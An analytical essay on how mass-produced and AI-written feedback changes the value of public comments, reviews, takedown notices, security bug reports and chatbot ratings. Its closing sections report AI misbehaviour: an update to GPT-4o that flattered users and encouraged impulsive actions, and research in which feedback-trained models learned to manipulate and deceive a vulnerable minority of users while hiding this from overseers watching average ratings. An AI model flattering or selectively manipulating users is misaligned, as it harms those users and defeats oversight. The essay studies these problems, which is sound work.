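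In its published responses, the EPA acknowledged about four-fifths of the organisations' comments and about the same share of the campaigns. But it referred to each organisation's comment 14 times on average and to each campaign only three times. The researchers also compared the changes commenters requested with the changes made to the rules, on five features such as deadlines and which businesses the rule covered. The final rules were consistent with 42% of the changes organisations requested and 26% of those the campaigns requested.

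The gap between 42% and 26% is weak evidence that the EPA ignores the number of comments. Campaigns mostly wanted stricter rules, while regulated companies wanted lighter duties or later deadlines, which may be easier to grant. The EPA might also have made some of the changes without any comments. How it replied is more informative. Balla (2020), in *Fake It Till They Make It*, told a congressional committee that the agency usually gives a whole campaign one brief reply, but answers each argument in a detailed comment separately. He thought that campaigns had neither made rulemaking more democratic nor buried the EPA in useless information.

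Most campaigns are also much less sinister than the net neutrality case. Environmental groups, unions and progressive organisations ran about three-quarters of those that Balla studied, and industry ran the rest. Judge-Lord matched millions of comments to the campaigns behind them and found that wealthy interests rarely use such campaigns to simulate public support. An agency that treats 10,000 form letters as one comment is therefore often disregarding 10,000 real people who agreed with the letter. This is partly excusable because individuals' mass comments tend to contain little new or specific information, according to research cited in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025).

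Officials still use the totals when it suits them. The EPA's own guidance says that commenting "is not a vote", but *EPA’s Shocking Actions to Gain Support for Its Water Rule*, a Daily Signal opinion piece hostile to the rule, reports that the agency's administrator cited 87% support for it after the agency had received over a million mass-mailed comments. This gives campaigners a reason to keep sending form letters even if the letters persuade no official.

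ACUS advised agencies in 2021 to use software that groups identical comments, to consider posting one example of each, to label comments they know are computer-generated, and to let people disown comments sent in their names. It took no position on how much weight an agency should give to the number of comments. Balla, Bull, Dooling and colleagues, whose research informed this advice, concluded in 2022 that mass and fraudulent comments were not a crisis for US regulation. The advice and the conclusion both predate cheap language models that can give every copy of a letter its own wording.

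### AI-driven campaigns in 2025 and 2026

Local bodies are more exposed to mass-produced comments than federal agencies because they usually receive few comments. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 to reject rules promoting electric heaters over gas ones. The board's agenda items typically draw only a handful of comments, but it had received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform, had generated them for a public affairs consultant, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

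Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 people named on the emails to check whether they had sent them. Five replied. Two confirmed their messages, and three said they knew nothing about them. Five replies are too few to show whether the campaign was mostly genuine or mostly fabricated, and people who discover an email sent in their name may be more likely to answer. One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written.

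CiviClick's chief executive denies that the company used AI in this campaign. He says it contacted more than half a million people in the region, in which case a response from about 4% of them would be enough to produce 20,000 messages. Insiders said the emails almost certainly influenced the board, but the board was under other pressure too, including opposition from almost 40 local governments and a threat of legal action from a federal prosecutor. The vote was 7–5, so one member switching sides would have prevented a majority against the rules, and the emails could have mattered even if most members ignored them.

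A campaign much smaller than the EPA's median of 408 submissions may have been enough to influence the Bay Area's air regulator. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a software company sent the regulator at least 85 letters on behalf of a business group, raising concerns about the cost of replacing gas water heaters. Staff noted the local opposition and recommended a year's delay.

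In New Mexico, investigators could examine where the comments came from. A developer needed an air quality permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI, and the state received 17,419 comments. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments*, describes what the state's attorney general found:

- Between 10,000 and 10,600 comments contained the same letter in favour of the project. They came from about 9,000 internet addresses, most of which sent one each.
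- About 4,700 comments, mostly against the permit, came from just 17 internet addresses.
- One computer sent 22 comments in the names of public officials, local governments and organisations. Several of the officials said that they had not written or authorised them.

Counting each internet address once would leave about 9,000 apparent supporters and remove almost all of the 4,700 comments from the 17 addresses. That count would be a poor measure of opinion because one address can serve a whole office or a stall where campaigners collect comments. Some residents also said that their names appeared on supportive comments without permission after canvassers for the project had approached them. The attorney general did not say who was responsible or whether anyone used AI. He asked the environment department to set the suspect comments aside as unverified, and to consider reopening the comment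 period if it could not verify them. The department had already changed its comment portal in August, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026).

AI can also help large numbers of people express an opinion they really hold. When a go-kart track in Sydney was at risk of losing its lease, its operators appealed to their followers on social media. According to RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood*, the followers used AI to help them send the council 3,682 submissions, when the previous record for a planning application was 800. The operator boasted that the 345,000 words would take staff 45 days to read. The submissions averaged only about 94 words, and one person could read them all in about a week, so most of the 45 days would have to be spent processing them. The council could reasonably conclude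 that the track had thousands of fans, but it probably did not receive thousands of distinct points about the car park they were competing for.

British councils also face mass-produced objections. Peters reports in *Drowning in AI tide* that an AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to one planning application in Manchester in 2025. Some councils are considering word limits or asking residents to explain their concerns aloud.

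Japan's government received 41,421 comments on its national energy plan, the most ever for such a plan. The industry ministry suspected 46 people of using AI because each had sent at least ten comments. One person sent 457. The ministry had also found people discussing AI drafts on social media. *Massive public comment submission with generated AI*, which summarises a newspaper report, estimates that the 46 sent about a tenth of all the comments, an average of roughly 90 each.

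Japan's government published the consultation results only one day before the Cabinet approved the plan, according to Japan Beyond Coal's *Cabinet approves 7th Strategic Energy Plan*. About four-fifths of comments on a related climate plan called for deeper emissions cuts than the government had proposed. The environment minister kept the original target because officials had already considered those arguments, according to e-mc2.gr's *Japan disregarded widespread calls to raise its 2035 emissions goal*.

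His answer is consistent with reading comments for new arguments, but also with ignoring them. According to Arab News Japan, the campaign group CNIC thinks Japanese officials seldom revise drafts after public consultation because they have already settled them informally with the interested parties. If CNIC is right, AI gives officials a convenient reason to ignore comments they would have ignored anyway.

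An AI developer could make the same mistake by closing 5,000 reports of a known fault as duplicates. It would then not know how many people the fault affects, which may determine how urgently it should fix it. To count them accurately, it would also have to guard against one person sending 5,000 differently worded reports.

### Fake reviews and the price of a purchase

Product reviews resemble feedback on AI more closely than comments on a proposed rule do, because reviewers describe something they have used. Reviews also have a long history of fraud. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio monitored Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. Usually, the reviewer bought the product, gave it five stars and then got a refund from the seller. Amazon could confirm the purchase but could not see the refund.

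The researchers tracked about 1,500 of these products. Ratings, reviews and sales rose while sellers were buying reviews. After the sellers stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, especially for new products. This suggests that the sellers were mostly promoting poor products rather than helping good new ones get noticed. Amazon deleted many of the reviews, but on average more than 100 days after they appeared, by which time they had already helped sell the product.

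Suppose a $20 product has 40 honest reviews that average 3.5 stars. Buying 20 five-star reviews raises the average to 4.0 and costs the seller about $400 in refunds. A language model would save each reviewer a few minutes of typing, but the seller would still pay the $400. On sites that accept reviews without a purchase, writing them was most of the work, and AI removes nearly all of it. Votes and ratings on AI models often require no purchase either.

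Measured shares of AI-written reviews are fairly low. Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software, examined almost 30,000 reviews of popular Amazon products in 2025 and judged about 3% to be AI-written. Of these, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the others. But 93% of the AI-written reviews were marked as verified purchases, and a buyer who asks a chatbot to write up an honest opinion has not written a fake review. The 3% figure therefore does not measure fraud, and it omits AI-written reviews that the detector missed.

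Readers cannot identify machine-written reviews. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), Meng, Harvey and colleagues asked people to distinguish real reviews from AI-generated ones. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing, and language models did no better.

Platforms can examine who posted a review as well as what it says. In a second paper, *Detecting Fake-Review Buyers Using Network Structure* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and colleagues showed that products with bought reviews tend to share reviewers. Sellers recruit from the same limited pool of people, so a few hundred accounts appear repeatedly across unrelated products. Better wording doesn't hide this pattern. To avoid it, a seller would need many more accounts with believable histories. An AI developer that keeps user IDs could look for the same kind of overlap among accounts that send reports.

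Governments have also banned fake reviews. A US rule that covers AI-generated reviews took effect in October 2024, and a British ban followed in April 2025. Amazon and Google promised Britain's competition authority in 2025 that they would do more to find and remove fake reviews. A ban gives platforms and sellers a reason to behave better, but someone still has to identify the fake ones.

Ratings were a poor guide to quality even before AI could write reviews. In *Navigating by the Stars*, De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016) compared the average Amazon ratings of 1,272 products with test scores from Consumer Reports, an American non-profit. The average correlation was 0.18, so ratings accounted for only about 3% of the variation in test scores. This is partly because owners care about things laboratories do not score, such as appearance. Even so, people who blame AI for making ratings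 unreliable may be overestimating how reliable they used to be.

### Takedown notices sent by software

Copyright owners have automated their complaints more completely than anyone else. Under a 1998 US law, an owner can send a search engine or website a notice asking it to remove infringing material. A company that removes the material promptly is protected from lawsuits over it, so it has a strong reason to comply without asking many questions. Copyright owners use software to search the web for copies of their works and send notices in bulk. By late 2024, they had asked Google to remove more than 10 billion search results.

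Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, checked a random sample of more than 1,800 requests from about 108 million in a public archive. Most were automated requests to Google's search engine. In 4.2% of the sample, the material was plainly not the work the sender claimed to own, which would mean about 4.5 million mistaken requests among the 108 million. Altogether, 28.4% raised some question about validity, for example because the notice might not have identified the material properly or the use might have been legal, as with criticism or parody.

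These takedown notices kept much of their value even when there were too many for any human staff to read, because each includes a web address and names a work, and software can compare the two. Software has much more trouble deciding whether a copy is legal. Likewise, a program can confirm from a stored conversation that a chatbot gave a reply, but may not be able to tell whether the reply was harmful.

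Automation was not always the main source of bad notices. Urban and colleagues also examined requests to Google's image search, many of which came from individuals and small businesses. About 70% were questionable, mainly because one person had sent more than half of them. Without that sender, the figure was about 37%. One very active user can therefore make a channel's error rate unrepresentative of its users in general.

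YouTube lets anyone request a copyright removal through a public form, but only rights holders it has approved can use its more powerful tools. Its first copyright transparency report, which covers the first half of 2021, shows that the rate of attempted abuse was more than 30 times as high on the public form. Approved senders would lose a valuable tool if they misused it, and YouTube had already excluded many likely abusers, but the report doesn't show how much each of these contributed to the difference. An AI developer that gave proven reporters a faster channel would probably benefit from both effects, but would hear less from people with only one fault to report.

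### One household and 6,852 noise complaints

Even when complaints are true, their total can give a misleading impression of how many people are complaining. *Airport Noise NIMBYism* (Dourado and Russell, 2016) reports that Reagan National Airport in Washington received 8,760 complaints about aircraft noise in 2015, and that 6,852 of them came from a single home. That household averaged nearly 19 complaints a day without needing AI, while everybody else made 1,908 in the whole year.

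A service called Airnoise soon made such persistence unnecessary by selling subscribers a physical button that identifies the aircraft overhead and files a complaint with the airport. The complaint includes the flight's details, so it is more accurate than most people could manage from memory, and the airport can confirm from its own records that the plane passed over. But even after confirming 6,852 flights, the airport could not tell from those records whether the noise bothers one household or an entire city.

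Aircraft noise can bother many people even where a single home sent 78% of the complaints. In 2021, the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US civil aviation, published a survey of more than 10,000 people living near 20 airports. Among people exposed to the noise level the agency uses to decide which homes are significantly affected, about two-thirds were highly annoyed. The older research behind its policy had implied about 12%. The complaint count exaggerated how many people complained, but officials who discounted it would have underestimated how many people the noise bothered.

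AI agents could produce this pattern in reports about chatbots. A user who tells an agent to report every factual error it notices might send a developer 500 accurate reports a month. Each could help fix a fault, so a limit of ten reports per user would throw away useful information. But if the developer ranked faults by the number of reports, it would prioritize whatever this user happened to ask about.

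### Checkable content, identity or a stake in the outcome

Of these channels, copyright notices lost the least value when they could be mass-produced. Their senders have a strong interest in removing too much, some are careless, and many never look at what their software sends. Most notices were still usable, and the most convincing explanation is that the receiver could compare the claim with the material. Comments on proposed rules also kept their value when they contained data or an argument, since an official can assess an argument without knowing who wrote it.

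To judge how many people hold a view or have a problem, the receiver must know how many different people sent the messages and whether they are typical. Content that the receiver can check doesn't show either. Names were almost useless for counting people in the net neutrality case because anyone could type them in. Amazon's purchase records were better, but sellers could get round them by refunding buyers. Reagan National knew where its complaints came from, so Dourado and Russell could show that most of them came from one home. Even a perfect count of the households that complained would have missed the many people who were annoyed but did not complain.

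A sender's stake in the outcome explains less than the theory of costly signals might suggest. The broadband industry, the Amazon sellers and the household in Washington all sent so much because they had a great deal at stake. On YouTube, it seems to have helped that approved senders had something to lose if they were wrong.

Suppose a developer receives 1,000 reports that its chatbot gives wrong drug doses, and stored conversations confirm 900 of them. If those 900 came from 30 accounts, the developer has excellent evidence that the fault exists, but also evidence that at most 30 users reported it. The fault might affect nobody else, or it might affect 100,000 people who never checked the dose. Reading the other 100 reports more carefully or asking all 1,000 senders for identification would not show how many people are affected.

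## What did AI do to security bug reports?

Copyright notices kept much of their value because the receiver could compare the claim with the material. Similarly, a programmer can test whether the bug in a security report exists. The maintainers of curl test every report and publish the results, so outsiders can see how AI changed the share of reports that described real bugs.

curl is free software that moves data across networks. Phones, cars and televisions contain it, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at about 30 billion. Anyone who thinks they have found a vulnerability, meaning a bug that an attacker could exploit, can report it to the project's security team. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, describes a team of seven experienced maintainers who were getting three or four reports a week. They question the reporter and run any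 test code, which can take from hours to several days. Most reports turn out not to describe a vulnerability.

### From invented bugs to real ones

Finding a flaw in curl used to take a lot of time and skill, so few people sent a report without doing some work first. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk in which Stenberg estimated that about one report in six used to be a real vulnerability. By early 2026 the rate had fallen to one in 20 or 30, because people were asking a chatbot to find a security problem and forwarding whatever it wrote.

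One report from May 2025 described a new attack through HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic. It included a demonstration and debugger output, but the debugging session was fake and the supposedly vulnerable function did not exist in curl. Stenberg admitted he had wasted far too much time on it.

The maintainers tried several remedies. They asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. They banned offenders, who could open a new account the next day. Shaming people in public helped a little. curl had also been paying rewards, from $500 for a minor vulnerability to $10,000 for a critical one, and Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that these would stop on 31 January.

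Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April, security reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, almost all of them involved AI, and 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024.

The maintainers still had more work than before. At 3.5 reports a week with 4% confirmed, they would have had one vulnerability to fix every seven weeks and about 3.4 reports to reject each week. At 7 reports a week with 15.5% confirmed, they would have about one vulnerability to fix and almost six reports to reject each week.

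### Was it the money or the tools?

Ending the rewards removed one motive for sending weak reports, and the number of reports did fall in February. But curl had also stopped taking reports through HackerOne, a platform that connects outside researchers with companies and software projects, and moved to GitHub. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg wondered whether people hadn't found the new address yet. After curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards, reports arrived faster than ever. The move may therefore explain much of the February drop, and rewards were clearly not needed to attract a large number of reports.

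Rewards do not seem to have been necessary to attract bad reports either. At Stenberg's talk, someone from a project that had never paid rewards said bad reports had risen by 600%.

Better tools are a more convincing explanation for the rise in quality. People from 27 other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. He had asked informally on social media, where people who had noticed no change had little reason to answer. Still, curl's decision about its own rewards cannot have improved the reports sent to the Linux kernel. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites a benchmark on which language models found under 20% of vulnerabilities at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

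Companies that pay for bug reports are less positive. GitHub's *Raising the bar* describes a sharp increase in reports that show no real security impact, some of which include no demonstration. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* says the share of valid reports was always fairly low and AI has made the problem dramatically worse. One possible reason is that rewards still attract people who send anything that might earn money. Another is that outsiders can download and run all of curl but not much of what these companies operate, so their AI tools have fewer chances to test a suspected bug before reporting it.

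HackerOne's platform-wide figures are inconclusive. In April 2026 HackerOne (2026) announced that submissions had grown 76% in a year and that the share confirmed as exploitable had stayed at about 25%. If submissions had grown that much over the whole reporting year, valid reports should have grown about as fast. But HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* counts 84,900 valid reports in the year to June 2025, and its *Security Research Report 2026* counts 92,194 in the following year, a rise of about 9%.

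The surge may have come late in the year, many reports may not have been checked yet, or "valid" and "exploitable" may mean different things. The April figures also come from a press release for a service that checks reports. They are weak evidence that the share of true reports held steady across the industry.

### A month without reports

By late spring curl was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) describes spending almost all his days on them and says his wife had become worried about his hours. The project then refused all vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, except from customers with paid support contracts.

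The maintainers felt better within days, according to Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026). They returned to reviewing new features and fixing documentation. No company bought a support contract so it could reach them during the break, which Stenberg took as a sign that commercial users were not worried. He did not yet know whether attackers had benefited.

Stenberg (2026) expected a wave of saved-up reports in August. The first arrived half an hour after the channel reopened, but he had counted only seven by the end of that week, one of which was a confirmed low-severity vulnerability. The rate was still low a week later, when an AI tool misled one researcher into reporting a problem that wasn't real.

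A general summer lull probably doesn't explain this, because Stenberg was also on security teams at other projects, where reports had not really slowed in July. Perhaps people who search for bugs with AI had pointed it at software whose maintainers were accepting reports. If so, closing the channel prevented some reports instead of delaying them. Users who had been harmed would be more likely to return and report in August, because they would still have a grievance.

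The quiet lasted about a month. By 5 September there was a long queue of reports again, most of which Stenberg attributed to one security company, Aisle, in that week's newsletter. curl's release of 14 October fixed 24 vulnerabilities. Within days, new reports were arriving at about ten a day, according to his newsletter of 24 October. A month later, Stenberg counted eight in a week, none of them a vulnerability. Swings this large probably depended much more on who was scanning curl than on how safe the code was.

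The October wave also led curl to ask people, from 26 October, to report vulnerabilities of low or medium severity in public. It keeps only the more serious ones private until it has fixed them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that public reporting gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the minor ones, but it also lets outsiders help assess and fix them.

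### When is a report true?

curl also joined a free scanning service that Anthropic offers to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. On 5 November the service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

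The completely wrong one proposed a patch that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

The confirmed rate, the share of reports that prove true when checked, is 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if ordinary bugs count too. This difference easily causes confusion. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questioned Anthropic's accuracy because, in an early tally, curl had decided that 19 of the first 34 findings were not vulnerabilities. But in the final tally, all but four findings were real problems of some kind.

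The 11% is also not directly comparable with April's 15–16%, because curl had raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. An overseer that tightens its definition of harm could likewise see its confirmed rate fall even if the reports stayed the same.

Stenberg's main reservation was that AI tends to find bugs that no user has ever encountered. Many depend on strange combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. Users report a bug because curl did something they didn't expect, so maintainers used to learn from a report both that a bug existed and, usually, that it had bothered someone. When AI finds the bug, they often learn only that it exists.

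Ignoring such reports would still be dangerous. Stenberg wrote in his 14 November newsletter that Anthropic had found a vulnerability in curl that the project rated high severity. When he wrote *The pressure* that spring, the most recent vulnerability of that severity was from October 2023.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The same shift is visible on a larger scale in Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its most capable models. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) gives these totals for open-source software on 2 November:

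| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but they had reviewed only 17% of all findings. Anthropic also sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers, with a warning that some might be false. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the 94% includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix, so it overstates how many findings were new and useful.

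*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that on 22 May the dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws, 97 of them patched. By November the patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a patch had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, gives a lower count of 217 fixed. Cornelißen attributes the difference to flaws that maintainers patched but that Anthropic's separate register doesn't list as "fixed". VulnCheck also found that the register gained only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November, while the total number of findings grew by almost 12,000. Part of that gap arises because maintainers can hardly have fixed flaws they had only just heard about. But much of the delay comes before maintainers hear about the flaws at all. Anthropic describes itself as "bottlenecked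 on our human capacity to validate these findings".

Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) include an example from the company Contrast Security, which describes an AI scan of a large business application that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in labour. Each finding therefore cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost $36 to check, excluding any fixes. The half hour is an assumption, and it would be far too low for curl.

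In the slides, Stenberg adds that better reports take longer to check. Maintainers can close a report once they notice it blames a function that doesn't exist. For a plausible report about a real bug, they have to work out whether an attacker could exploit it and how much damage that could do. The rise in quality therefore increased the time needed to check each report while the number of reports was also growing.

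HackerOne's 2026 report finds that the average time to resolve a report fell from 135 days to 62, but the number of valid reports still open grew by 131% between 2024 and 2026. Meanwhile, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period before Anthropic may publish a flaw from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Attackers can use AI to find the same flaws, which is a good reason to fix them quickly, but shorter deadlines don't give maintainers more people to do the work.

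Senders can take on some of the checking. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted vulnerability search service that verifies each finding and attaches proof before reporting it. It has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, and 80% have been fixed. The comparison with Anthropic's 12% is rough, because Cornelißen's figures are self-reported and a small number of reports is easier to deal with. Still, it suggests that maintainers will act on AI-found flaws when someone else has checked them.

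AI has also brought curl some help with repairs. In 2026, the project had accepted code from more than 200 people by late November, more than in any earlier year, and Stenberg thinks many of the newcomers used AI. They had more to work on once curl began handling minor vulnerabilities publicly. But maintainers have to review what they send, and curl now allows each contributor only two unfinished proposals at a time.

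### Bugs that can be repeated, and conversations that can't

A good bug report contains a reproducer, a short program or set of steps that triggers the bug. Writing a reproducer used to be among the hardest parts of reporting a bug, but Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says it now takes "just a prompt or two". Maintainers can run the reproducer to see the bug. The reporter's AI can also run it before sending the report, which is probably a large part of why AI-written bug reports became so much more accurate.

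Some faults in AI systems can be tested in much the same way. If a prompt reliably makes a chatbot reveal another customer's data, the developer can confirm this by entering it. HackerOne's 2026 report finds that valid reports about AI systems grew by 222% in two years, and those about misinformation by 455%, though it gives no counts. Its previous report found growth of 210% in a single year, so if the definitions match, nearly all of the 222% increase had happened by mid-2025.

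Other faults appear only occasionally, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose it recommends a dangerous dose in one reply out of 200. A developer who asks the question 50 times has a 78% chance of never seeing the dangerous answer, and would need to ask about 600 times for a 95% chance of seeing it. The stored conversation shows that the user who complained got the dangerous answer, but not how often other users get it.

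A claim that a model has got worse is harder to check, because it compares two versions. If a coding agent's success rate fell from 80% to 75%, a tester would need to run about 1,100 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Outsiders usually can't run the old version any more. The Claude Code users who complained in spring 2026 were right that the tool had got worse, but most could offer only their impressions as evidence.

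Complaints about manipulation are even harder to verify. Two people can read the same conversation and disagree about whether the chatbot pressured the user or encouraged them, and repeating the conversation won't settle the disagreement. Users who have been successfully manipulated may also see nothing to report. Better AI tools could describe what happened more fully, but they could not confirm these complaints the way a reproducer confirms a bug. Fabricated complaints about manipulation may therefore remain a problem long after invented bugs have become rare.

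Even where AI developers can check complaints, curl's approach would be difficult to copy. Curl's seven specialists struggled with one report a day, and a popular chatbot could easily get thousands. Developers would also face Stenberg's problem with bugs that nobody has encountered. If an AI agent searched for wrong answers and reported them accurately, its reports would not show that a person had relied on any of those answers. To find out whether anyone had, the developer would have to look for the same fault in conversations from before the agent started searching.

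## Can ratings be trusted when the AI shapes them?

Rating a chatbot's reply was always easy, so the fact that text is now easier to write affects ratings much less than reports. But ratings have two older problems: few users give them, and a chatbot can win approval without helping anyone. Training on ratings can make the second problem worse.

### Who presses the button?

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's own developers use. The 372 regular users in its random sample had about 6,300 conversations with the assistant. They rated roughly 200 turns, or 0.6% of the total, and left 98% of conversations unrated.

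The developers showed what they thought more often in their messages. The researchers had a language model look for satisfaction or frustration in each follow-up message, and it found one or the other in about 8% of turns, with frustration about seven times as common as satisfaction. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) likewise found positive feedback in only 1.25% of users' messages, because people often end a conversation once they have what they want. In the logs, these users may look much like people who gave up.

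Ratings agreed only moderately with the tone of the messages. Just 32 turns had both a rating and a non-neutral message, and the reported test result implies a correlation of about 0.5. Developers who sounded more negative in the first four weeks were only slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four, with a correlation of 0.15.

Users can also react negatively for reasons other than a bad answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) considers two such reasons: unclear prompts and the model's refusal to answer. A user may vote down a correct refusal.

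Poor design partly explains why users don't give feedback. Frik and colleagues found that feedback tools were often hard to find, used unclear terms and offered users little in return. People respond much more when they have signed up to give feedback. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports that 11 participants in a trial of an AI system gave feedback 96 times over 111 conversations.

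A low response rate would matter less if the people who rate were typical. Suppose 10% of replies disappoint users, and disappointed users rate 4% of the time while satisfied users rate 1% of the time. About 31% of the ratings will then be thumbs-down. A developer could correct for this if those two response rates stayed constant, but they probably change.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Who's in Charge?* when they analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or only the mix of people giving ratings had changed. For example, if a model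 makes fewer basic mistakes, users will downvote fewer of them, and other kinds of conversation will make up a larger share of the ratings.

### How approval becomes a training goal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals include accuracy, safety, and whether users like the answer.

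Users vote on replies that already exist, but training has to score new ones. Developers commonly do this with a preference model, a second model that learns from people's past choices to predict which responses they would prefer. OpenAI does not say how it turned thumbs votes into a reward signal.

A vote doesn't show why the user approved. The answer may have solved the problem, or it may have been friendly, sounded confident or agreed with the user. Training on votes reinforces any of these traits that tend to win approval. And if users can't distinguish a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, their votes can't teach the model to do so. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, Anthropic's researchers found in 2023 that preference models often favoured well-written answers that affirmed a misconception over more accurate ones.

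A small change can be enough to alter which reply scores higher. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the training process scores a candid reply and a flattering one.

| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the main reward signal | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Predicted user approval | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Total if approval counts for 20% | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Total if approval counts for 30% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

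Once approval counts for more than 25% of the total score, the flattering reply beats the candid one, even though the candid reply still does better on the main signal.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It combined several adjustments that had each looked beneficial, including changes to memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

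The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests, but none of the company's release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it. This kind of test compares versions by thumbs votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers, however, thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update.

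The A/B test was a weak check on flattery because it relied partly on the kind of vote that the update had trained the model to win. A model would have done well whether it had become more helpful or only more flattering. A good result therefore provided little evidence on the question the testers had raised, since its likelihood ratio was close to 1.

Users soon posted many examples of the chatbot's excessive praise on social media, Fortune (2025) reports. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

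OpenAI doesn't say which evidence convinced it, but public posts could let users compare the chatbot's responses, which separate votes could not. A user may be pleased when a chatbot calls their business plan brilliant, and press thumbs-up. If hundreds of people then post that they got the same praise for unrelated plans, they can all see that it meant very little.

The episode is better evidence that ratings failed to catch the problem than that they caused it, because OpenAI made several changes at once and described its analysis as early. OpenAI says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift. Its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

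### Approval from people the AI misleads

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already produced a more extreme version of this problem. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target that 2% while behaving appropriately with the rest.

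If 60% of ratings are normally thumbs-up, and manipulation raises that to 95% among the vulnerable 2% of users, the overall figure rises to just 60.7%. An overseer who watched only the average rating could mistake the manipulation for a slight improvement.

Sharma and colleagues have since found a related pattern among real users. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than rated conversations in general, as did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. The share of thumbs-up was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words or judgements in ways that didn't reflect their own values, and these users had often expressed regret. Ratings therefore seem to reflect some of the harm that users recognise, but harm that users don't recognise can look like success.

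This evidence compares different conversations, so it can't show how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Severe cases were also rare. In a separate sample of ordinary Claude conversations, the most common severe type, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

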